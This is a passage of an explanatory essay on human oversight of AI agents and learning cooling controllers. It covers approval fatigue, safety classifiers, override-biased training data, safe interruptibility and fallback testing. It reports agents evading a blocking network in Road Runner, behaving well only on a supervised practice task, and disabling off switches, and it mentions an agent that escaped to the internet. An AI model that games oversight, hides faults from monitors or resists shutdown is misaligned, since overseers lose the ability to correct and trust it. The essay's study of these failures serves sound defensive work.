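The averages could also change because dissatisfied users leave, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 leave, the share who approve automatically doubles from 20% to 40%. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users were unusually keen. To rule out this explanation, researchers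 would have to follow the same accounts from their first session to their 750th.

In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. These interruptions mostly steered the work, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more dangerous actions.

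Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This could be because staff sensibly checked a better system less often, or because they had become complacent.

### What independent studies found

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. The rate stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026, even though users delegated more of the work. Over much of that period, the share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all of the final code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

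This is only an indirect test of experience, because new users kept joining. The number of software projects in the data more than tripled between April and September. The logs also miss many failures, since a user who abandons the agent's work may never publish the session.

Most corrections came after the agent had finished. Users objected to its work, reported a failure or redirected it after about 46% of prompts. This figure is approximate, because the responses were labelled by a language model that agreed with human judges on 79% of test cases. It suggests that counting interruptions misses most of the supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, and found that the developers also set limits before the agent starts and plan the work with it.

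Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But Baumann and colleagues found that in the published logs it asked less often than people interrupted, in only about 3% of turns.

Surveys give some support to the idea that people replace approval with monitoring, but also suggest that their attention fades. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. About 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, but a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. People tend to overstate their own care, so they may be less careful than these figures suggest.

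*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) and those who didn't (67%).

Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve requests with less review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. This fits a shift from approval to monitoring only if they watch the agent more closely while it works. Wu and colleagues leave that question to later research. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how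 often people had used agents. These percentages don't measure mistakes, because approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be reasonable.

### A test with dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate AI model checks actions that could do harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so users are no longer asked to approve each action. The full automatic approval in the February study had no such check.

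Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason for the change that users approved 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and cited "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

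A better test is to see what people do with a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a special test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic also ran the automated check on the same commands. Its published totals give the following breakdown:

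| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89%. The testers added little to the check, catching just 5% of the commands it missed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone.

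Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely cause, and the result fits the laboratory finding that people miss more failures late in a session. But testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach 50 of them. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, so differences between testers may explain part of the decline.

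The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't protecting their own work, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers, but only a rough guide to how often users miss them in practice.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

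Several differences could explain the higher figure. The session was short, the requests were in plain language, and unwanted actions were common. Some of these actions were also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of these participants let the assistant do and may have found helpful. The experiment suggests that the poor result in Anthropic's test doesn't reflect a fixed limit on human attention, though it can't show which difference mattered most.

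Another result from Yan suggests that fewer approval requests may not be enough. Some participants could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. They saw fewer approval requests than people who were asked to approve every action, yet blocked fewer of the unrequested actions overall.

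### How reliable is the automated check?

In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Data from real use also support the check, though less conclusively than the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common harm was overall. Anthropic still recommends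 that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval by a person. If the agent is running with no one to ask, Claude Code ends the session instead.

False alarms alone could also reach the limit of 20 and return a long unattended job to the user. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 blocks.

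People may pay more attention to a request that arrives rarely, after repeated blocks, than to one of many routine requests in a day. This may justify returning the decision to the user, even though people's poor performance was a reason for introducing the check. Anthropic gives no figures on how well people decide in this situation.

### Why people reject plans more often than steps

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions, according to Anthropic. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the logs they collected. The step in which the agent finishes planning and is about to start work made up 0.1% of its tool use but was the last step in 14.7% of interrupted turns.

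One reason may be that a plan is easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests show a raw command on a single line, so the user learns little about its purpose or effects. In a review of 290 incident reports, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 incidents and uninformative requests to 31. These counts don't measure how risky either practice is, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

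People also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may reject a safe one because they prefer a different design or realise that their instructions were unclear. The 39% is therefore evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

### From coding agents to physical plant

The largest data sets come from Anthropic's studies of its own product, and the company benefits commercially if customers let its agent work for longer. It also used its own AI models to classify much of the data. The independent studies partly make up for this, but they too cover coding or everyday computer tasks.

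Supervising a coding agent is easier in some ways than supervising an AI that controls machinery. A programmer can test the agent's work before using it and often restore an earlier version if something is wrong. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. Interrupting a coding agent usually leaves the files as they are while the user decides what to do, whereas a cooling plant needs another controller to take over immediately. If a cooling operator reviews the AI controller's work only afterwards, the servers may already have overheated.

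Coding agents also need correction far more often than a reliable cooling controller does. A programmer who objects to every second response has constant reminders to pay attention, so even if programmers really do interrupt more as they gain experience, that would be weak evidence about an operator whose controller has worked for months. The test with a single dangerous command is closer to that operator's situation, but the testers were asked to approve the command, while an AI controller that changes setpoints every five minutes acts without asking.

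## What does a learning controller learn from being overridden?

An override changes the records that engineers use to retrain an AI controller. Engineers retrained BCOOLER every day, so an override on Monday could affect its choices on Tuesday. Depending on how engineers use the records, a controller may learn to avoid the mistake that led to the override, or learn that the mistake was harmless.

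### How an override can hide a mistake

Suppose a server room is at 24°C and must not exceed 30°C. The AI controller cuts the airflow to save energy, and the room warms by 0.15°C a minute, a rate that would bring it to 33°C in an hour. After 20 minutes, when the room has reached 27°C, an operator notices and switches to rule-based control. The room peaks at 28°C and then cools.

Engineers later train a model to predict the highest temperature in the hour after each action. The record for this action shows 28°C, so the model learns that the action is safe, and the AI controller will probably choose it again. A caution margin like BCOOLER's would not help much, because all ten of its neural networks would learn from the same misleading record.

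A more attentive operator makes the distortion worse. If the controller takes this action ten times and the operator stops it eight times, the recorded maximum averages 29°C, which is within the limit. If the operator stops it only five times, the average is 30.5°C, and the model learns that the action is unsafe.

A controller trained on a careful operator's rescues may depend on those rescues continuing. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives the example of a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but will not be there afterwards.

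### Correcting the record

One remedy is to discard the data recorded after the switch to rule-based control. The engineers then know that the room had reached 27°C after 20 minutes, so the one-hour maximum without the switch would have been at least 27°C. They can train the model not to predict anything lower, but the remaining data doesn't show that the maximum would have been 33°C.

Deleting the whole episode can be worse. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with a steady action worth 1/2 on average and a risky one worth 1/3. Someone interrupts the risky action whenever it turns out badly, and the engineers delete those episodes. The remaining good outcomes average 2/3, so the risky action looks better than the steady one. The agent then chooses it more often, which leads to more interruptions.

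Engineers can instead keep the episode and mark who was in control at each moment. The model can then learn separately what happens when the AI stays in control and what happens when the rules take over. This works only if the AI sometimes stayed in control after similar actions. If operators always intervened, engineers have to simulate the missing outcomes.

The engineers can also penalise the controller for each override, without estimating what would have happened had the operator not intervened. But this penalises the controller for the operator's mistakes too. In the earlier example of an operator who caught 90% of errors, 96% of the overrides were needless. A controller trained on them would mostly learn to avoid settings that look odd, and could save much less energy.

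### BCOOLER's fifteen-minute look-ahead

BCOOLER was less exposed to this distortion than the one-hour model because its training targets covered only 15 minutes. For each constrained measurement, Luo and colleagues recorded the highest or lowest value in that period. In the server-room example, the period ends five minutes before the override, so its maximum of 26.25°C is correct. Only about the last three commands before a switch have targets that include the rules' effects.

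With a short look-ahead, however, the model can't learn that an action leads to 33°C after an hour, so the controller would correct course only when the room was within about 2 degrees of the limit. That may be too late if the cooling equipment responds slowly.

Luo and colleagues trained BCOOLER only on data from its own control, even though they had about ten times as much from rule-based control. They left out the rule-based data for a reason unrelated to overrides: the rules kept many settings constant, so the model couldn't separate the effects of those settings from everything else. For example, it failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use.

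Training on AI-only data removes the rules' actions from the record, but it doesn't by itself correct a target that covers a period starting under the AI and ending under the rules. It can also leave gaps in the data. If operators switch to the rules every hot afternoon, the remaining data will contain few hot afternoons, and the model's predictions will be least reliable in the conditions that worried the operators.

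### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to keep interruptions from influencing what an agent learns. In its example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in, and it earns nothing. Going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers wanted it to go out.

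Their definition uses three quantities. I(h) is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates whether the history so far, h, calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button. θ is the probability that the agent obeys, and π_INT is the policy it follows when it does. With π as the agent's own policy, the probability of taking action a is

θ·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h)

The agent's policy is safely interruptible if, for every I and π_INT, θ can rise towards 1 over time in such a way that

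V* − V^π → 0

V^π is the future reward the agent would collect if nobody interrupted it again, and V* is the most that any policy could collect. Both start from the history that the interrupted agent produced. The gap between them must shrink to zero over time, so that the agent eventually behaves as well as if no further interruption would ever come. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

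The definition lets the agent ignore some interruptions while it learns. If a person always stopped it in the same situation, it could never find out where its own actions would have led. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule is to obey each interruption with probability θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1 and a step every five minutes, the agent would still ignore about 9% of interruptions after a year. It chooses at random again at each step, so it would probably obey five minutes later. A smaller c makes disobedience rarer but slows exploration.

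Few plant owners would accept an override designed to fail sometimes. In the Trane buildings, the override switch was outside the AI controller, BCOOLER, so the controller couldn't ignore it. An agent with such a switch may never learn properly about situations where operators always intervene.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning methods. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate towards

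r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa instead moves it towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a_next)

where a_next is the action that actually comes next, even if an interruption imposed it.

Suppose the reward r is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the best next action is worth 10. An interruption forces a different action worth 4. Q-learning updates its estimate toward 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa updates toward 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so it learns lower values for states that lead to interruptions.

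Orseau and Armstrong prove that being interrupted can permanently change an agent's behaviour. In their example, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a state where nobody interrupts it or 1 per step by moving to a state where someone might. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the agent is interrupted at least half the time after moving, moving is worth at most 1.75, and the Sarsa algorithm learns to stay. The fix is to update Sarsa's table of action values using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

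The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, while its policy gradually settles on the action it estimates to be best. Cooling plants and neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly. BCOOLER's training targets also recorded what happened over 15 minutes, including anything the rule-based controller did after a switch, so the Q-learning result doesn't cover BCOOLER.

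### What safe interruptibility leaves out

The theorem describes an agent's behavior in the limit, but not how long the agent takes to get there. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Scheduled interruptions are another open problem, because an agent that knows it will be stopped at 2 a.m. should prepare for it.

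Ignoring interruptions can also be harmful. Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to any case where the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose, including when the agent's own machinery is damaged. They found that methods that ignore interruptions also ignore such damage. A cooling controller that assumes its next command will work could let a room warm up while relying on a stuck valve.

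A more basic limitation is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers have specified the right reward. Operators often override a controller because its objective leaves something out, such as noise from a fan or wear on a pump. An agent that learns nothing from the override will keep making the same mistake.

### Learning from overrides on purpose

Other researchers treat overrides as training data. A simple approach is to train the controller on the action that replaced its own, but this can reproduce the error in the server-room example. Phan and colleagues tested this approach while developing Neural Simplex, on controllers that had to keep a simulated pendulum upright. They trained controllers with two learning algorithms and tested each from the same 1,000 starting positions. Controllers trained on the fallback's replacement actions made an unrecoverable move in every test, while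 those trained on their own rejected actions, with a large penalty, never did. The first group's training data contained no evidence that their original actions were bad.

Replacement actions are more useful if the aim is to imitate a skilled person. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), an expert takes control when the system enters a dangerous situation, steers it back to safety and then returns control. The system trains on the expert's actions, including the recovery. In a cooling plant, this method requires an operator who knows good settings, whereas switching to the rules does not require one.

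*RLIF* (2023) derives its reward from the person's decision to intervene, so the correction itself needn't be good. But it is hard to tell which action led to the intervention. In the server-room example, the operator intervenes 20 minutes after the airflow cut. The controller has issued several more commands by then, so penalizing only the latest one would miss the cut that caused the problem.

The moments before an override can also help a system recognise when it needs correction. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trained two detectors on records of people correcting a robot. The detector trained on the moments just before people took over activated in all ten runs without a person, while the one trained on the periods when a person was in control never activated. The first detector was still unreliable, identifying only 17 of 36 new interventions in one task.

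### An experiment with imperfect corrections

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people intervene. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than after a single bad action. Their corrections were often poor. The actions they chose implied a route to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. After 30% of their interventions, the robot was further from the goal than before.

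The researchers therefore used corrections as hints about what to try, giving the robot a small bonus for the person's actions while it continued to learn from its own successes. Reinforcement learning normally passes credit back to earlier actions, so rewarding a correction can also reinforce the mistake that made it necessary. The researchers had to stop the bonus from spreading in this way. In a simple navigation test, the spreading bonus caused the agent to get stuck before reaching its goal.

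They then compared their method with one that also learned from task success and imitated corrections, but had no bonus. Both were used to improve a pretrained two-armed robot:

| | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle put into a backpack pocket | 50% of 30 attempts | 0% of 30 attempts |
| Coffee beans poured into a beaker | 70% of 10 attempts | 30% of 10 attempts |
| Training time under human control, bottle | 18.1% | 25.2% |
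| Training time under human control, coffee beans | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The coffee result, seven successes against three, could easily be chance. The bottle result is much clearer, but the takeover counts come from one training run per method, so some of the difference may be particular to those runs. A person also watched the robots continuously while they learned, unlike in a cooling plant that runs for months.

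As a controller improves, people override it less often, so learning from overrides becomes slower. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block bad moves in the video game Pong, then trained a second network to do the blocking. Collecting 120 examples of bad moves took about four hours, because the untrained agent attempted one in every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid bad moves, it attempted about one in every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

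### When fewer overrides are a bad sign

If a controller is penalized for being overridden, it can reduce the penalty by behaving better or by making mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose a controller makes 100 harmful decisions a month. Operators can see the effects of 60 on their screens and override them, while the other 40 slowly wear out pumps. If retraining removes 54 of the visible ones and none of the hidden ones, overrides fall by 90% but harmful decisions fall by only 54%. If the controller also starts making 20 new decisions a month that save energy but wear out the pumps, harmful decisions fall by only 34%.

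In the game Road Runner, an agent trained by Saunders and colleagues could score more by deliberately losing a life on the first level and replaying part of it. A blocking network stopped the usual way of doing this, and the agent received a penalty for each blocked move. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to wait in a corner of the screen where the network didn't detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without supervision. The agent found this gap through random exploration and the higher score reinforced it, so it didn't need to understand the network.

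The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the network's training examples, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. They could do this because deaths were easy to count even when the network missed them, whereas pump wear is much harder to notice.

Langlois and Everitt built a simulation in which a supervisor tested an agent's policy on a practice task before letting it act on a real one. Both tasks had a flaw that the agent could exploit for extra reward, and the supervisor aborted the real task if the agent exploited the flaw in the practice task. Q-learning tried to exploit both flaws, so the supervisor kept stopping it. In all 100 training runs, a method that searched directly for the highest total reward behaved properly on the practice task and exploited the flaw in the real one. Langlois and Everitt say the Q-learning agent is arguably preferable, even though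 it earned less, because its failures made the flaw obvious.

In simple simulations, some learning methods have also produced agents that disable their off switch, while others have left it alone.

A learning controller can start making more harmful decisions when operators become complacent and check it less, even if its design doesn't change. Suppose a harmful setting saves $5 of energy before anyone can react, and engineers charge the controller $10 for each override. If operators override the setting 90% of the time, the average charge is $9, and the controller learns to avoid it. If they override it only 30% of the time, the average charge falls to $3, and the setting becomes worth using.

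A falling number of overrides can mean that the controller has improved, that operators have stopped looking, or that the remaining faults are harder to see. Engineers can tell which only by measuring harm separately, for example with vibration sensors on the pumps. They should keep some of those measurements out of training, since a controller trained on all of them may again leave only the faults that the sensors do not detect.

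## What keeps an override usable?

A rule-based fallback can fail unnoticed long before anyone needs it, because a plant under AI control doesn't rely on it from day to day. In the Trane experiments, the rules ran each plant every other day, so someone would soon have noticed a broken fallback. In ordinary operation, months may pass between overrides. Plant owners can keep an override usable in several ways, but all of them take energy or staff time, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

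### How an unused fallback decays

Rules go out of date when the plant changes and nobody updates them. Suppose engineers replace a chiller with a larger one that needs at least 40 litres of water a second instead of 25. They give the AI controller the new limit but forget to update the rules. The chiller runs well until an operator overrides the AI. The rules then slow the pumps to 30 litres a second, and an interlock stops the chiller because the flow is below the new minimum.

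Sensors decay in a similar way. The rules may control the pumps using a pressure sensor that the AI controller ignores. If that sensor drifts, the AI's performance doesn't suffer, so nobody has a reason to repair it. A sensor that both controllers use can also go unrepaired, because a learning controller may compensate for its error, as BCOOLER did with a chiller thermometer. This kept the plant running well but hid a symptom that might have led a technician to fix the thermometer.

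Operators who joined after the AI controller was installed may never have seen the plant run under rule-based control. They can still use the override, but they don't know what normal operation looks like afterwards. They might mistake an ordinary temperature swing for a second fault and start adjusting valves by hand.

A successful test therefore doesn't stay valid indefinitely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that evidence about one configuration of a system can't be presumed valid after a material change, and that changes in calibration and human behaviour can alter the risk. If the rules worked in January and engineers replaced a chiller in March, the owner should test them again after the replacement.

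### Running on the rules on purpose

The most direct remedy is to let the rules run the plant on a schedule. If the AI controller saves 13% of the energy and the rules run the plant one day in 14, the average saving is

13% × 13/14 ≈ 12.1%

A plant that would spend $1 million a year on cooling energy under rule-based control saves $130,000 a year with the AI, minus about $9,300 for the days it runs on the rules.

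In return, the owner finds out sooner when the fallback has broken. Suppose faults that disable the fallback appear at random at a rate of λ a year, and a test every T years reveals them. The chance of a fault between two tests is about λT, and on average it goes undiscovered for half the interval. The fallback is therefore broken for a share of the time of about

λT/2

This approximation works when λT is small. If such a fault appears once every two years on average, the fallback is broken about 1% of the time with a test every 14 days and 6% with a test every three months. With a yearly test, the exact calculation gives 21%. After five years without a test, the fallback has a 92% chance of being broken.

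The best test schedule depends on how much a failed override would cost. Testing the fallback every 14 days instead of every three months costs the example plant about $7,900 more a year. If operators need the fallback twice a year, the extra tests prevent about one failed override every ten years. The extra tests are worth it if a failed override does more than about $78,000 of damage, which is plausible for a server hall but not for an office building.

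The calculation assumes that each test reveals every fault, but a short test on a mild day won't. The previous controller's effects can last for hours, so a ten-minute run mostly tests the switch. A mild day can't show whether the rules can cope with a heatwave. BCOOLER saved the least energy in hot weather, so testing the rules on a hot day gives up the smallest savings, but hot weather leaves less room for error. A careful owner would start on mild days and work up to hot ones, with the AI controller ready to resume.

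Regular days on the rules also provide a current baseline. If the AI controller's advantage over the rules shrinks from 13% to 5%, engineers can see that something has changed. These days may make operators better at handling a real override, but that is less certain because the relevant experiments used other tasks and lasted only hours.

### Returning tasks to people

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether a short period of manual work makes people better at monitoring automation. They used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiment on complacency, with automation monitoring the engines. At first, all groups were poor at noticing when the automation missed a fault. Partway through, some participants had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed,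 they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had relied on it throughout.

The benefit appeared whether everyone in a group got the task back or only those who had been monitoring poorly. A plant could therefore give the exercise only to operators who need it, if it can measure their monitoring. But the experiment had only three 30-minute sessions, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts a month.

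In an earlier experiment, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether switching back and forth does harm. Eighteen people did three simulated flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then all by hand again. Each person did this four times. The researchers found no significant loss of performance when people resumed the automated task. With only six people for each automated task, they could have missed a moderate loss, and they didn't test longer periods of automation.

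The same report describes a simulated complete failure of automation. A routine detected either a constant or a changing share of malfunctions for 100 minutes, and then the researchers shut it off for the last 20. People who had worked with the constant routine got better at finding malfunctions after the shutdown, but they didn't catch up with those who had worked with the changing one. Poor monitoring habits may therefore persist for a while after automation stops, which is a reason to correct them before an emergency.

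In a cooling plant, the closest equivalent would be to turn off the automatic fault alarms on one chiller for part of a shift, leave the interlocks active, and have the operator look for faults. Choosing setpoints by hand would practise a different skill, which operators need only if the rule-based automation fails too. Either exercise takes time from other work, and operators may miss a real fault during it.

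### Training that includes failures

Operators may know that a system can fail without ever having dealt with a failure. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested the effect of experiencing failures on 24 people who supervised a simulated process plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check its diagnoses against the plant's readings. Some had encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others had only been told that the aid could make mistakes.

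The people who had experienced failures during training checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. But many participants still checked too little, and the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experiencing failures makes people check more, but weaker evidence that the extra checks prevent accidents.

For an AI controller, instructors could replay past faults in a simulator and mix in settings that look strange but are correct, because trainees who see only faults might learn to override everything unusual. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend teaching staff how to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses, and what to do if an output is invalid. This is useful in cooling plants because an operator who can't judge a dozen setpoints may still hear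 that a pump is straining.

### Planting test faults

Airports check whether baggage screeners are paying attention by using software to add the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray picture of a real bag. The software notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was artificial. This gives the screener feedback and lets the airport measure a detection rate, which it couldn't do with real threats alone because they are too rare.

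Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss a target. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search images for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted threats make targets less rare, so they could improve detection as well as measure it.

Planted faults would probably be too rare in a cooling plant to produce that improvement. One a week among 2,016 five-minute decisions is a rate of 0.05%, far below the lowest rate in the experiment. But they would still help measure how often operators catch such faults. If operators caught 40 of 52 planted faults in a year, their true detection rate for such faults would probably be between 64% and 86%. This is much better evidence than a year in which nobody noticed a real fault.

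Simulated faults used to test operators should appear only on their screens and disappear if a real alarm sounds. If an operator responds with an override, the system can record it and reveal the test before the plant switches to rule-based automation. Engineers also have to keep these overrides out of the AI controller's training data, or the controller would learn to avoid settings it never chose.

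The main risk of planting faults is that operators begin to treat real ones as tests. With one planted fault a week and one serious real fault a year, about 98% of the faults they see are planted. Airports reduce this problem by telling screeners that an item was a test only after they have responded to it, and plants should do the same.

### Showing the controller's limits

A good display can help operators notice the need for an override before an alarm sounds. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested this on 59 drivers in a simulator. While the car drove itself through snow, some drivers saw a continuous display of the system's uncertainty about its ability to keep driving. They trusted the car less than the other drivers and took over faster when they had to. But they also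 spent less time looking at the road, so a display that fails to show a problem could leave people worse off than no display.

A display could replace a confidence figure like Google's with how close each temperature is to its limit, how soon it would reach that limit at the current rate, and what the rules would do now. This information doesn't depend on the controller's estimate of its own accuracy, though it does depend on the sensors.

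Some researchers instead want operators to be able to see why the controller acts as it does. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) simulate the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and train decision trees and a language model to imitate a learned controller. With a decision tree in control, an operator can trace the exact conditions that led to a setting. The language model's explanations are in ordinary words and easier to follow, but a plausible explanation may not be the real reason for an action.

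Naug and colleagues want the explanations to increase users' trust. More trust would help an operator who overrides good settings too often, but it could make a complacent one check the controller's settings even less. A better test of an explanation is whether operators who read it catch more of the controller's mistakes. CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI are adequate for industrial plants.

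### A trial period without control

Before an AI controller takes over, a trial in shadow mode lets operators learn how it behaves without having to intervene. If the trial lasts four weeks, the plant forgoes the controller's 13% saving for that time, which reduces the first year's average saving to 12%.

In four weeks, the controller would make 8,064 decisions, too many to review one by one. Engineers can sort them by how much they differ from the rules and ask operators to judge those that differ most. Cases where operators disagree with the controller and turn out to be right are useful for training and for setting new limits.

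To keep the AI from acting during the trial, the plant can send it data without accepting commands back. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer this arrangement because it gives an attacker no permanent route into the plant. The trial exercises the rules, but they start to decay once it ends, so later tests are still needed.

### Measuring the time to halt

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every job in which the company's researchers run models, including training and evaluation.

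Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software temporarily stores recent permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again. A cooling plant must keep running, so it can't stop when its override system fails, but it can switch to rule-based control.

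The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. In September 2026, before announcing Control Room, OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a closed training environment (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). A faster switch doesn't help much if most of the delay comes before anyone uses it.

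OpenAI had already set a deadline in August for deciding whether to pause a job. Under the procedures described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the job if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. With a 35-second halt, the job would stop at most just over an hour after detection, and the halt would take less than 1% of that time.

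The rule also makes stopping the default when there is uncertainty. A cooling plant could do the same by switching to rule-based control if nobody has explained an alarm within a set time. This would cause some needless switches, but they do little harm in a cooling plant, and an operator's absence would no longer count as approval of the AI's settings.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose the time from detection to containment as one criterion for judging AI in critical infrastructure. For a plant, it helps to divide this time into parts, because each has a different remedy. In the earlier example of a server hall that warms by 1°C a minute, an alarm sounds at 27°C and the switch has to come by 29°C. The owner might set these targets:

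| Check | How to measure it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm to operator's order | Unannounced drill | 1 min 50 s |
| Order to rules in control | Time of the first rule-based command the equipment carries out | 10 s |
| Rules in control to end of warming | Hall temperature during a test | 3 min |
| Time since the last full day on the rules | Operating log | 14 days at most |
| Equipment changes since that day | Maintenance log | None |

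A switch that took 35 seconds instead of 10 would leave the operator 25 fewer seconds to decide. If operators regularly miss the first target, a faster switch won't make up for it, and the owner should lower the alarm threshold or automate the switch.

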